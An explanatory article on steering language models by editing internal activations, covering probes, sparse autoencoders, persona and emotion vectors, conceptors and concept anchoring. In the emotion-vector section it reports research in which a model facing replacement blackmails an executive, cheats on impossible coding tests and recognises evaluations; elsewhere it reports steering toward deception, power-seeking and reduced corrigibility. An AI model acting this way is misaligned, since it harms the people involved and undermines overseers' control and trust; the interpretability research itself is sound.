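# Using learned latent structure to control model behaviour: from organised representations to steered outputs

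## From organised representations to control

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights, which are numbers learned during training, to produce a new list. The list a layer produces for one input or one token (a word or part of a word) is an *activation*. The *latent space* of a layer is the space of all activations it could produce.

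Training usually scores only a model's outputs, so nobody chooses how its internal activations are arranged. Even so, the activations for inputs that a person would group under one concept (red things, polite sentences) tend to be near one another, or to differ from those for other inputs by roughly the same shift.

*Steering* uses this organisation to control a model's output. An engineer edits the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights or the prompt. If flattery, for example, is represented at a definite place in a language model's latent space, a small change there might be enough to reduce it, although that depends on more than how well the latent space is organised.

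### Directions, dot products and projections

Most language models are transformers, and the usual place to edit a transformer is its *residual stream*. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a sequence of intermediate activations, in which each layer takes in the current activation and adds its result to it. The model decodes the last activation into a prediction of the next token. In GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, each activation consists of 1,600 numbers.

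A *concept direction* is a direction in such a space along which a concept's presence varies. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the idea as a sum. Each concept i (their word is "feature") has a direction W<sub>i</sub>, and when several concepts are present with strengths x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on, the activation is x<sub>1</sub>W<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>W<sub>2</sub> + …

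Two operations account for most uses of directions, and two dimensions are enough to illustrate both. In this example, the activation is h = (2, 1) and the concept direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

- The *dot product* multiplies matching entries and adds the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. That is how far h extends along v, and so how strongly the concept is present. A linear *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations, computes a dot product like this and compares it with a threshold.
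- The *projection* of h onto v is the part of h that lies along v, here 2 × v = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The concept has gone from the reading. Adding 3 × v to h instead gives (3.8, 3.4), and the reading rises from 2 to 5.

Subtracting the projection onto v suppresses a concept, and adding a multiple of v steers the model towards it. Both edits changed both numbers in the list because v does not line up with either coordinate. Concept directions in a residual stream usually don't line up with coordinates either. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying an invertible transformation to the activations, then undoing it in the weights that follow, would give a model that behaves identically but has completely different coordinates. So there is no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as number 417, to represent a particular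 concept, and someone who wants the direction for a concept has to search for it.

Not every concept is represented as a direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong claim, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak claim that some are. The strong claim has counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. Adding a fixed vector works when a concept lies on a straight line, as Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* notes, but a circle requires a different method. Even where a direction exists, it may belong to a slightly different concept from the one the researcher had in mind. Lee and colleagues give the example of OthelloGPT, a model trained on records of Othello games, which represents pieces as "mine" or "yours" rather than as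 black or white. Linear probes for colour reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%.

### Superposition, and what "well organised" can mean

A space with n dimensions has room for at most n orthogonal directions (directions at right angles to one another, with dot product zero). Networks often represent more than n concepts by letting the directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call *superposition*. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) shows that in a toy model with n dimensions, some features have to overlap once the model represents more than n of them.

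Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present in most inputs, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and storing an extra one reduces the reconstruction error more than the interference increases it.

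The pentagon arrangement makes it hard to edit one feature without affecting the others. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a probe along one feature reads 0.31 when only its neighbour is present at strength 1. Projecting out that one feature shortens the vectors to the two far corners by about 41% each and leaves the remaining features on a single line. This problem is much smaller in large models, because the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the overlap between any two concepts can be slight. But it is still not zero, and nothing in ordinary training keeps it small for the particular concept that an engineer will later want to remove.

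"Well organised" can therefore mean several things. A concept may be *separable*, meaning that a simple rule can distinguish activations that have it from those that don't. It may be *at a known place*, so nobody has to search for it. It may also be *the only concept there*. A separable concept may still be hard to find, and one at a known place may share it with other concepts. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) found such sharing in small colour models, where red lay on a known axis but erasing that axis also destroyed cyan.

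The opposite problem arises when a model represents one concept in several places. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model talk about the bridge. In *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a 2026 summary of the colour work, Fraser asks how anyone would know that they had found *all* such directions. If researchers suppress only the directions they know about, the model may still be able to represent the bridge through one they missed.

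### Four links

Organisation is a fact about activations, and control is a fact about outputs. To get from one to the other, four things have to hold:

1. The concept has a place in the latent space.
2. The model reads from that place: on ordinary inputs, the later layers' results depend on what is there.
3. An edit there changes the output.
4. The change is the wanted one and little else.

There is good evidence that networks have places of the kind the second item requires. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of how the layers of two language models communicate, found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them out. But this has to be shown case by case, and theory offers limited help. Lee and colleagues describe a result by Park and colleagues (2024), who asked separately whether all the example pairs for a concept share a subspace,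 whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved that a suitable choice of dot product unifies the three. The proof covers only the last layer, where the model scores each possible next token by a dot product with the activation, so that reading and acting nearly coincide. It does not cover the middle layers, where steering tends to work best.

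The requirement that little else should change has a formal version too, called *causal selectivity*. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as Pr(z | ℓ + αℓ<sub>m</sub>) = Pr(z | ℓ), where ℓ is the activation, ℓ<sub>m</sub> is the direction for one attribute, α is the size of the push, and z is some other attribute of the output. Pushing along ℓ<sub>m</sub> by any amount should leave the probability of z unchanged. Overlapping directions make exact equality hard to achieve, so in practice one has to ask how large the violations are and which attributes they affect.

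### Why a readable concept may do nothing

A concept can have a clear place in a model's latent space without the model using it. Suppose a network has a two-number latent (a, b), where b is 1 if the input is red and −1 otherwise. If the output is 2a, changing b has no effect on it.

A probe on b is always right, and b is very well organised. It is separable and lies on a known axis that it shares with nothing else. For a red input with a = 3, the latent is (3, 1) and the output is 6. Changing b to −1 changes the probe's prediction to "not red", but the output stays at 6, even if b is set to 1,000. No edit along b can change the output, because the output weights (2, 0) have a dot product of zero with the b direction (0, 1).

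More data would not reveal the problem either. Suppose that in every example collected so far, red inputs happened to have a = 3 and all others a = 1. Then b would predict the output perfectly without influencing it. Editing b is the only way to find out whether it influences the output or merely predicts it.

A real network can apparently encode information that it never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) could read the tense of verbs from sentence models whose training task did not require it. A probe may also detect something other than the concept it was built for. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses truth probes that seem to have learned some other property, which correlates with truth in the training sets but diverges from it in slightly more general settings.

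The links can also break less obviously, when an edit along a direction changes the output even though the model does not read from that direction on real inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network that takes one number x, computes three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output is always x. The first hidden number copies the input but has no effect on the output, just like b above. The second is always 0 on real inputs, but would affect the output if it changed. They then replaced the part of the activation along the diagonal between these two numbers with its value from another input. If the network is running on 1 and the replacement comes from a run on 5, the hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

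A genuine change of input would have given the same output. But the edit produced it through a number that the unedited network never uses, while the third number, which normally carries the signal, kept its old value. (They add that in so small a network this distinction depends partly on the choice of axes. It has more substance in a real model, which has separate components.) This may not matter to someone who only wants the output 5, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network keeps its record of x on that diagonal, and that conclusion would be a poor basis for predicting what the same edit will do elsewhere.

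### From finding directions to building them in

The first steering methods all worked on already trained networks. They grew out of arithmetic on word vectors in 2013, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen", and image generators from around 2016, where moving along one direction in latent space added a smile to a face. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), a retrospective of this work, dates the first steering of language models through latent space to a 2019 study of LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded transformers. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) introduced the term "steering vector".

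"Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models" used the term "steering vector" more narrowly than it is used now. For a given sentence, the researchers froze the smallest version of GPT-2 and used gradient descent to search for one vector that, when added to the model's activations, would make it produce that sentence word for word. Vectors added in the middle layers reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the target text. Vectors added at the input embeddings scored 34, and those added just before the output scored under 7.

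Exact recovery is weaker evidence about concepts than it seems, because in the 2019 LSTM experiments a vector could also make the model produce random strings of up to 28 tokens, nearly without error. A random string corresponds to no concept, so an optimised vector can evidently control the output without relying on any structure a person would recognise. A second result from Subramani and colleagues is more informative. They averaged the steering vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews and, separately, those of 100 negative ones, then added a multiple of the difference to the vectors for new sentences. This single direction worked for many sentences, at some cost in fluency. It changed "The desserts were very bland" to "the desserts were very tasty". In the opposite direction, a small push left "the taste is excellent!" unchanged, 1.5 times the difference produced repetitions of "bitter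 taste", and twice the difference produced "the taste is unpleasant".

In 2023, Turner and colleagues computed steering vectors without optimisation. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations as it processed another prompt. When they added a wedding vector at the most effective layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

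All of these methods work with the latent space that training has already produced. In 2025 Sandy Fraser, an independent researcher, proposed imposing a little structure on it during training instead. *Concept-anchored representation engineering for alignment*, Fraser's funding proposal on Manifund, lists among its goals known concept locations with "no search required" and the removal of specific harms without a general loss of performance. The resulting method, Sparse Concept Anchoring, uses a few labelled examples to pull a chosen concept towards a chosen direction.

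Fraser and Wielopolski give several reasons to expect this to be worthwhile. Networks become hard to reshape after an early period of training, so intervening from the start should help. Related concepts cluster anyway, so a fixed point for one concept can organise its neighbours. Only a small share of what a large model represents bears on safety, so fixing a handful of concepts should leave the rest of the space free. These reasons are plausible, but experiments on colour models with four or five latent dimensions can't establish whether they hold for language models. Fraser has since acknowledged missing aிclosely related 2024 method, gradient routing, which localises a concept by controlling which weights learn from which data.

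The strongest motive for anchoring concerns search. *SCA2*, the project page for Fraser's follow-up work on transformers, describes the danger of overlooking a fragment of a concept as a completeness problem that no method applied after training can rule out. That seems right, but anchoring doesn't automatically rule it out either, because pulling a concept towards one place does not by itself prevent a second copy from forming elsewhere. Anchoring determines where the concept is placed, but doesn't guarantee that the model uses the concept from there. That is much easier to arrange in the colour models, where everything the output depends on has to pass through four or five numbers. In a transformer the same information can travel by other routes, and Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether the model could bypass an anchored concept through the residual connections.

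## Finding a usable direction in a trained model

Deciding in advance where a model will represent a concept requires control over training. Most people who want to steer a language model get access to it after training, so they have to look for a usable direction in the representations it has already formed.

### Means, probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest method is to average the activations from text that shows the concept, average those from text that doesn't, and subtract the second mean from the first: v = μ<sub>+</sub> − μ<sub>−</sub>. This *difference of means* needs little data. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer at the end, and compared vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. The comparison used *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors after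 scaling both to length 1, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For most of the 36 behaviours in the study, 100 pairs were enough to produce a vector whose cosine similarity with the 500-pair vector was above 0.9.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose two polite sentences have activations (3, 2) and (5, 4), and their rude versions have (1, 2) and (3, 4). The means are (4, 3) and (2, 3), so v = (2, 0). Adding v to the first rude sentence's activation gives (3, 2), the activation of its polite version.

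So v steers perfectly here, but it is poor at distinguishing polite sentences from rude ones. Only the first number counts along v, and one polite sentence and one rude sentence both have a 3 there. A probe with weights w = (1, −1) does better, scoring both polite sentences 1 and both rude ones −1. Dividing w by its length gives a second candidate direction, (0.71, −0.71). But the smallest edit that raises the first rude sentence's score to 1 moves it to (2, 1), where none of the examples lie. The probe gives that point the same score as (3, 2) because it was trained only to separate the two classes.

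A probe needs labelled activations but not matched pairs. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fits a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of the concept as 1/(1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>), with a penalty on the length of w. An activation often has about as many dimensions as there are examples, so the two classes are easy to separate completely, and without the penalty the weights can then grow without limit. Across six models and six datasets, these probes averaged 81.9% accuracy over all layers, against 74.7% for a difference of means. However, the difference of means gave the steadier direction on average when Gao and colleagues repeatedly discarded a fifth of the training data and refitted, and neither accuracy nor steadiness shows which direction steers better.

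The third option is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which needs many activations but no labels. It rewrites an activation h as a long list z = ReLU(W<sub>e</sub>h + b<sub>e</sub>), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W<sub>d</sub>z + b<sub>d</sub>. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total size of the entries in z, so only a few entries (the "features") are active at once. Column j of W<sub>d</sub> is the direction for feature j. After training, someone still has to work out which feature, if any, matches the concept they care about. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, trained an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 and found that it spread each simple relation, such as "birth city", over hundreds or even thousands of features.

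### Layer, position and strength

The usual edit is h′ = h + αv, regardless of how the direction v was found. The remaining choices are the layer, the tokens at which to add the vector, and the strength α.

Researchers mostly pick a layer in the middle or somewhat later. Braun used layer 13 of 32. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, mostly worked about two-thirds of the way through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of their tests suggests that an edit made too early would act on the meanings of single words. They compared two messages in which a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, one with a dose of 1,000 mg and the other with 8,000 mg. The activation along a "terrified" direction differed systematically between the messages only in the later layers, once the model had combined the dose with the rest of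 the sentence.

The purpose determines which tokens to add the vector to. To change the tone of a whole answer, one adds it at every generated token. One can also add it at just the tokens that describe one of two options, to change how the model evaluates that option.

Strengths are hard to compare across studies because the units differ. Braun multiplies the raw difference of means by α, usually 1. Sofroniew and colleagues give α as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer, so a strength of 0.05 adds a vector one-twentieth as long as a typical activation. Gao and colleagues borrow a rule that sets α separately for each input. If the probe's current score is g = w·h + b and the desired score is g<sub>0</sub>, then α = (g<sub>0</sub> − g)/‖w‖, or zero if the activation already scores high enough. In the example above (with b = 0), the first rude sentence scores −1.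 A target probability of 90% corresponds to a score of 2.2, so α = 3.2/1.41 ≈ 2.3. The rule assumes that the probe's score tracks what the model will do.

### Persona vectors and emotion vectors

A chatbot forms a direction for flattery without being trained to have one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how Chen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for these directions, called *persona vectors*. Given a trait's name and a short description, a strong language model writes pairs of system prompts (standing instructions to a chatbot), one meant to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it. The target model then responds under both. The researchers average the activations over the tokens of each response, take the difference between the means for the two kinds of prompt, and keep the vector from the layer where it steers most strongly.

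When steered toward "evil" at a strength of 0.5, the model gave slightly less ethical advice that was still mostly helpful. At 1.5 it suggested manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produced extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Sycophancy and hallucination changed with strength in a similar way. Projecting the last prompt token's activation onto a persona vector also predicts, before the model starts its response, how strongly that response will show the trait.

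Lambert also reports a follow-up by Feng and colleagues, who extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension. Opposite ends pointed in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.84 for outgoing and solitary), while vectors from different dimensions were close to orthogonal. For nine of the ten, the measured trait rose almost linearly with α. But adding the "inventive" and "outgoing" vectors together raised extraversion by 1.13 and openness by only 0.20, so even nearly orthogonal vectors may not each have their full effect when combined.

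To find directions for emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token on, and subtracted the mean across all the emotions. They then removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, to get rid of confounds. The largest axis of variation among the resulting vectors correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant an emotion is, and the next at 0.66 with ratings of its intensity. The researchers don't find this surprising, since they expect that a simple embedding of the emotion words might show something similar.

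In one steering experiment, the model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (r = −0.74). Adding the blissful vector at the tokens describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the hostile vector lowered it by 303. Across the 35 vectors they tried, a vector's correlation with the Elo scores was a good predictor of its steering effect (r = 0.85). This is fairly direct evidence that the model acts on the same directions that a probe can read, which we couldn't conclude just from being able to read a concept.

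A second experiment used a scenario in which the model, working as a company's email assistant, learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" lowered it to 0%. These runs used an earlier snapshot of the model, because the final one recognised the test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, increasing the "desperate" strength from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. Some of the cheating transcripts showed no visible sign of desperation.

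Other effects were less orderly. With the "angry" vector, blackmail peaked at a strength of 0.025 and then declined, apparently because at higher strengths the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so a simple scale from good to bad moods can't explain the results.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) disputes a separate claim, that these vectors represent emotion *concepts*. It repeated the story procedure with static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context, and found that averages of these vectors can also be used to decode a story's emotion, even when the story never names it. For example, the words describing a man who is out of work, facing arrest and left by his wife usually appear near words about desperation, so his story is easy to classify as desperate.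 Directions from the stories did outperform directions from the emotion words alone, but by a modest 0.04 to 0.13 in AUC, a measure of classification on which chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. This weakens the argument from decoding but not the blackmail and cheating results, which came from editing the model.

### Why a direction fails on some inputs

Steering can work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. Braun tried to predict when this happens in Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, using 36 sets of two-choice questions. Each set tested one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behaviour, Braun computed a difference of means from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 new prompts. Braun measured the model's preference for the behaviour-matching answer as the difference between the scores it gave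 the two answers, and the effect of steering as the change in that preference. Braun also counted the share of prompts on which the change was negative; the thesis calls these prompts "anti-steerable".

Two properties of the training activations predicted whether steering would succeed, and both can be computed beforehand. One is how closely the pair differences agree in direction. If two pairs differ by (2, 3) and (2, −3), the mean difference is (2, 0), but each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.55 with it, and adding (2, 0) takes neither input to its partner. The pair differences aligned well with the steering vector for the six most steerable behaviours, but were scattered for the six least steerable, with some at right angles to it.

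The other property is how cleanly the two classes separate along the steering direction. Braun measures this as the distance between the class means divided by the typical spread within a class:

d′ = |m<sub>+</sub> − m<sub>−</sub>| / √(½(var<sub>+</sub> + var<sub>−</sub>))

In the politeness example, the means are 2 apart and both variances are 1, so d′ = 2. Behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer, as were behaviours with greater separation along directions from probes.

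Braun's explanation is that the model doesn't represent the hard behaviours along a straight line, so no single vector can fit them. A comparison of seven training prompt formats also supports this. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions, yet they performed about equally well overall and tended to do well on the same datasets. If bad prompts were the problem, some format should have fixed it. But scattered differences might also mean that a dataset groups several behaviours under one name, each with a good direction of its own. All of this evidence comes from one fairly old model giving single-token answers.

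### Subspaces and curved paths

If one direction is too few, an obvious remedy is to keep several. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, do this with a *conceptor*, a matrix that acts as a soft filter. They take the activations of 200 sentences, half from each end of a concept such as sentiment, and compute the matrix R that records how strongly the activations extend in each direction and how their coordinates vary together. The conceptor is

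C = R(R + a<sup>−2</sup>I)<sup>−1</sup>

where I is the identity matrix and a is a setting called the aperture. Along a principal direction of R with energy σ, the filter multiplies the activation by σ/(σ + a<sup>−2</sup>). With a = 10, so that a<sup>−2</sup> = 0.01, a direction with energy 1 keeps 99% of its size, one with energy 0.01 keeps half, and one with energy 0.0001 keeps about 1%. Steering replaces h with βCh, or with a blend of h and βCh, where β sets the strength.

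On 500 new prompts, Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, produced output with the sentiment conceptor that scored higher on sentiment than its unsteered output 68% of the time, against 56% for the better of two additive methods. The gains were small for political leaning (53% against 50%) and depressive language (54% against 50%). The researchers stress that their filter does less damage to the text. Blending produced degenerate output in 13% of configurations, compared with 58% for one additive baseline. But the rate was 30% for the other baseline and 38% for the stronger version of their own method, which replaces the activation outright.

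Both baselines push towards sentiment in general rather than positive sentiment, because neither uses the difference of means described above. One adds the average of all the training sentences, and the other first subtracts the average of random sentences from it. The conceptor has the same problem. C multiplies each component by a number between 0 and 1, so it can't turn a negative component into a positive one. The political conceptor raised the probability of left-leaning answers from 0.64 to 0.80 because the model already leaned left. The conceptors may also filter out very little. At an aperture of 10, the Gemma conceptors kept the equivalent of 196 to 198 directions, out of a maximum of 200 for 200 training sentences.

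Conceptors do add a way to combine concepts. The matrix I − C passes whatever C blocks, which makes it possible to keep one concept while filtering out another. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tried this on abortion and LGBTQ rights, whose subspaces overlap by about half. Keeping abortion and removing LGBTQ rights raised the probability of answers about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered the probability of answers about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22.

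Even a filter with several dimensions is flat, but some concepts may follow a curve. Suppose the activations for a mood lie along a quarter circle from calm at (1, 0) to excited at (0, 1). The difference of means is (−1, 1). Adding half of it to the calm activation gives (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle, where no activations lie. Adding all of it to an activation halfway along the arc gives (−0.29, 1.71), which is far outside the circle.

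Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, try to steer along the curve. They first use polynomial kernel PCA to map each activation to new coordinates that take in products of its entries as well as the entries themselves. A curved arrangement can become straight in these coordinates. They add a difference of means there, then map the result back to an ordinary activation. They also save the part of the original activation that the new coordinates don't capture and add it back at the end. The same step in the new coordinates changes the activations for different inputs in different directions and by different amounts.

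Their direct evidence for curvature is shaky. They compare the length of the shortest path between two activations with the straight-line distance, and treat ratios above 1 as a sign of bending. But they take the straight-line distance in a compressed code, while the path length reflects distances in the original activation space, so a mere difference of scale could also move the ratio away from 1. The steering results on two small models are a better guide:

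| Target | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 93.4 | 2.1 | 17 | 21 |
| Power-seeking | 14.9 | 2.9 | 47 | 16 |
| Self-awareness | 25.4 | 0.6 | 24 | 14 |
| Wealth-seeking | 6.7 | 2.3 | 28 | 15 |
| Rudeness | 100 | 61 | 26.1 | 85.7 |
| Humour | 75 | 85 | 28.2 | 54.9 |
| Sadness | 100 | 85 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
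| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 37.9 | 41.4 |

The first four rows give the rise in the probability of choosing the matching answer, in percentage points. The last four give the rise in a trait score out of 100, assigned by another language model. Curved steering does better in seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice behaviour, sometimes by a wide margin. In free text, neither method is consistently better, and for rudeness the better method depends on the model. Curved steering also needs more data and computation. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per attribute, while Braun needed a few hundred pairs, and each generated token requires a mapping into another space and back.

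### Binding chosen concepts to SAE slots

With all of these methods, the engineer still has to find where a concept is represented. Yang and colleagues' AlignSAE leaves the language model unchanged but trains the SAE to give chosen concepts fixed positions among its features.

They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people, then froze it. The concepts were six relations: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Their SAE had 100,000 free features and six reserved slots, one for each relation. For the first 50 passes through the data, it was trained only to reconstruct activations. For the next 100, they added three terms to the training objective to shape the slots. The first rewarded the SAE for activating only the slot that matched the question, such as the "university" slot for a question about a university. The second penalised correlation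 between the slots and the free features, to keep the free features from also encoding the relations. The third trained a small added classifier to predict the answer from the six slots alone.

In the sixth layer of the twelve-layer model (counting from zero), every relation had its own slot, and the right slot was the most active for 91% of questions whose wording was not in the SAE's training data. In the earliest layer, the binding mostly failed, with relations scattered over several slots.

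The researchers then tested control with *concept swaps*. They asked about one relation, added the direction for a second relation's slot to the activation, and counted a success if the model gave that person's correct answer for the second relation. Asked for Grace Wendy Rivera's work city with the "employer" slot amplified, the model answered "Blackstone", which is her employer. At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54% of the time at a strength of 1, 85% at 2, and 23% at 10. Of the wrong answers, 75% at a strength of 2 and 83% at 10 were still the right type, such as a university when the swap called for one. Pushing too hard seems to preserve the type of answer but lose the detail needed to pick the right one.

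A successful swap is good evidence that GPT-2 uses the direction. The slot's direction is the same for every person and doesn't contain the word "Blackstone", so the model has to combine it with what it has learned about Rivera. But the test covers only six relations and one-step questions, in a small model that Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned on exactly these facts. It also only tests adding a relation. The leakage penalty constrains how the SAE describes GPT-2's activations, but GPT-2 itself is frozen, so it might still use another record of the employer when the "employer" slot is empty.

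## Placing a concept during training

AlignSAE gives concepts fixed slots in a description of GPT-2 without changing GPT-2 itself. Sparse Concept Anchoring works on a model's own latent space. Fraser and Wielopolski train the network on its ordinary task with extra terms in its loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. One term grows when an example labelled "red" has an activation far from the direction they chose for red.

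Their network is an *autoencoder*: an encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the input from that list. The inputs are colours, written as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1, and the latent activation between encoder and decoder has four or five numbers. The total loss is

L = L<sub>task</sub> + λ<sub>sep</sub>Ω<sub>separate</sub> + Σ λ<sub>c</sub>Ω<sub>c</sub>

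L<sub>task</sub> is the squared difference between the original colour and the rebuilt one. Ω<sub>separate</sub> spreads the activations out, each Ω<sub>c</sub> helps place a concept, and the λs set how much each term counts.

### The terms of the loss

Before an activation reaches the decoder, the network divides it by its length, so (3, 4, 0, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). Every activation then lies on a sphere of radius 1, and the dot product of any two is their cosine similarity. Fixing the length removes one degree of freedom, so the latent space needs at least four dimensions to represent colours, which vary in three ways.

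The separation term raises the cosine similarity of every pair of activations in a training batch to the power 100, then averages the results. Only pairs that point in nearly the same direction or, because 100 is even, nearly opposite directions contribute much. Two activations 8 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.99 and contribute 0.37, while two that are 26 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.9 and contribute about 0.00003. Fraser and Wielopolski write that without this term, activations bunch together in small regions of the sphere, where it is hard to edit one colour without affecting its neighbours.

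The *anchor loss* places a concept by pulling its activations toward a chosen direction. For a normalised activation z and a direction v of length 1, the loss is 1 − z·v. If red's anchor is v = (1, 0, 0, 0), the activation (0.96, 0.28, 0, 0) has a loss of 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, and (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) has a loss of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. An activation directly opposite the anchor has a loss of 2. In terms of the angle θ between z and v, the loss is 1 − cos θ and its slope is sin θ, so the pull is 0.28 on the first activation and 0.8 on the second. Because the pull weakens close to the anchor, the task loss can still keep slightly different reds apart.

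Hue runs from red through yellow, green and blue and back to red, so a single direction is not enough to represent it. For concepts like this, the *subspace loss* sums the squares of the coordinates outside a chosen set of dimensions. Fraser and Wielopolski used it in some experiments to confine vivid colours, which they call "vibrant", to the first two dimensions. The hues formed a colour wheel in that plane, even though the loss doesn't specify where in the plane a colour should go.

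Both losses have repelling versions. The *anti-subspace loss* adds up the squares of the coordinates inside the chosen dimensions, so it pushes activations out of them. The *anti-anchor loss* is z·v when that is positive and zero otherwise, so it only affects activations within 90 degrees of v. To keep red's axis free of other colours, Fraser and Wielopolski apply the first to red's dimension and the second to the direction opposite red, where cyan would otherwise settle. Here is what each term gives for three activations:

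| Activation | Anchor to red | Subspace (dimensions 1 and 2) | Anti-subspace (dimension 1) | Anti-anchor (opposite red) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.28, 0, 0) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | 1.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

The attracting terms apply only to labelled examples, while the repelling terms apply to every example and so need no labels. An anchor alone was enough to suppress red at run time, but removing red permanently without damaging cyan also required the repelling terms.

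### Clearing a region before filling it

The first row of the table shows a conflict between the two losses. Its activation is nearly where the anchor term pulls it, yet it has the highest anti-subspace loss of the three, and that loss also applies to red examples. Fraser and Wielopolski handle this by changing the loss weights during the 1,500 training steps. The anti-subspace weight starts high, which clears the first dimension. From about step 200, the anchor term dominates and draws red into the cleared space, and by step 750 the anti-subspace weight is close to zero.

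The version without repulsion also uses a weight schedule. The anchor weight peaks in the middle of training and then decreases so that the network can improve its reconstructions. The separation weight falls almost to zero over the second half of training. Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed weights that worked well for any of their experiments.

They tuned the schedules by hand while watching the latent space change shape. The version with repulsion needed ten settings, each pairing a step with a weight. Tuning by hand is manageable for a network that trains quickly and has only a few latent dimensions. It would be much harder for a language model, whose developers can't watch thousands of dimensions change or restart a long training run for every adjustment.

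Fraser first tried a curriculum that introduced colours gradually, but got better results with a simpler method that trained on all the colours from the start and applied the extra terms selectively.

### Eighty-three noisy labels

The labels are meant to be as sparse and unreliable as labels on web text might be. Each time a colour comes up in training, it receives the label "red" with probability

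p = 0.08 × [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]<sup>8</sup>

where r, g and b are its amounts of red, green and blue. Pure red gets the label 8% of the time, an orange with r = 1, g = 0.5 and b = 0 gets it 0.8% of the time, and white never does. An average run had 83 labels, give or take 8, among 96,064 training samples, or about 0.09%. In the experiments with vivid colours, a similar rule labelled about 108 more.

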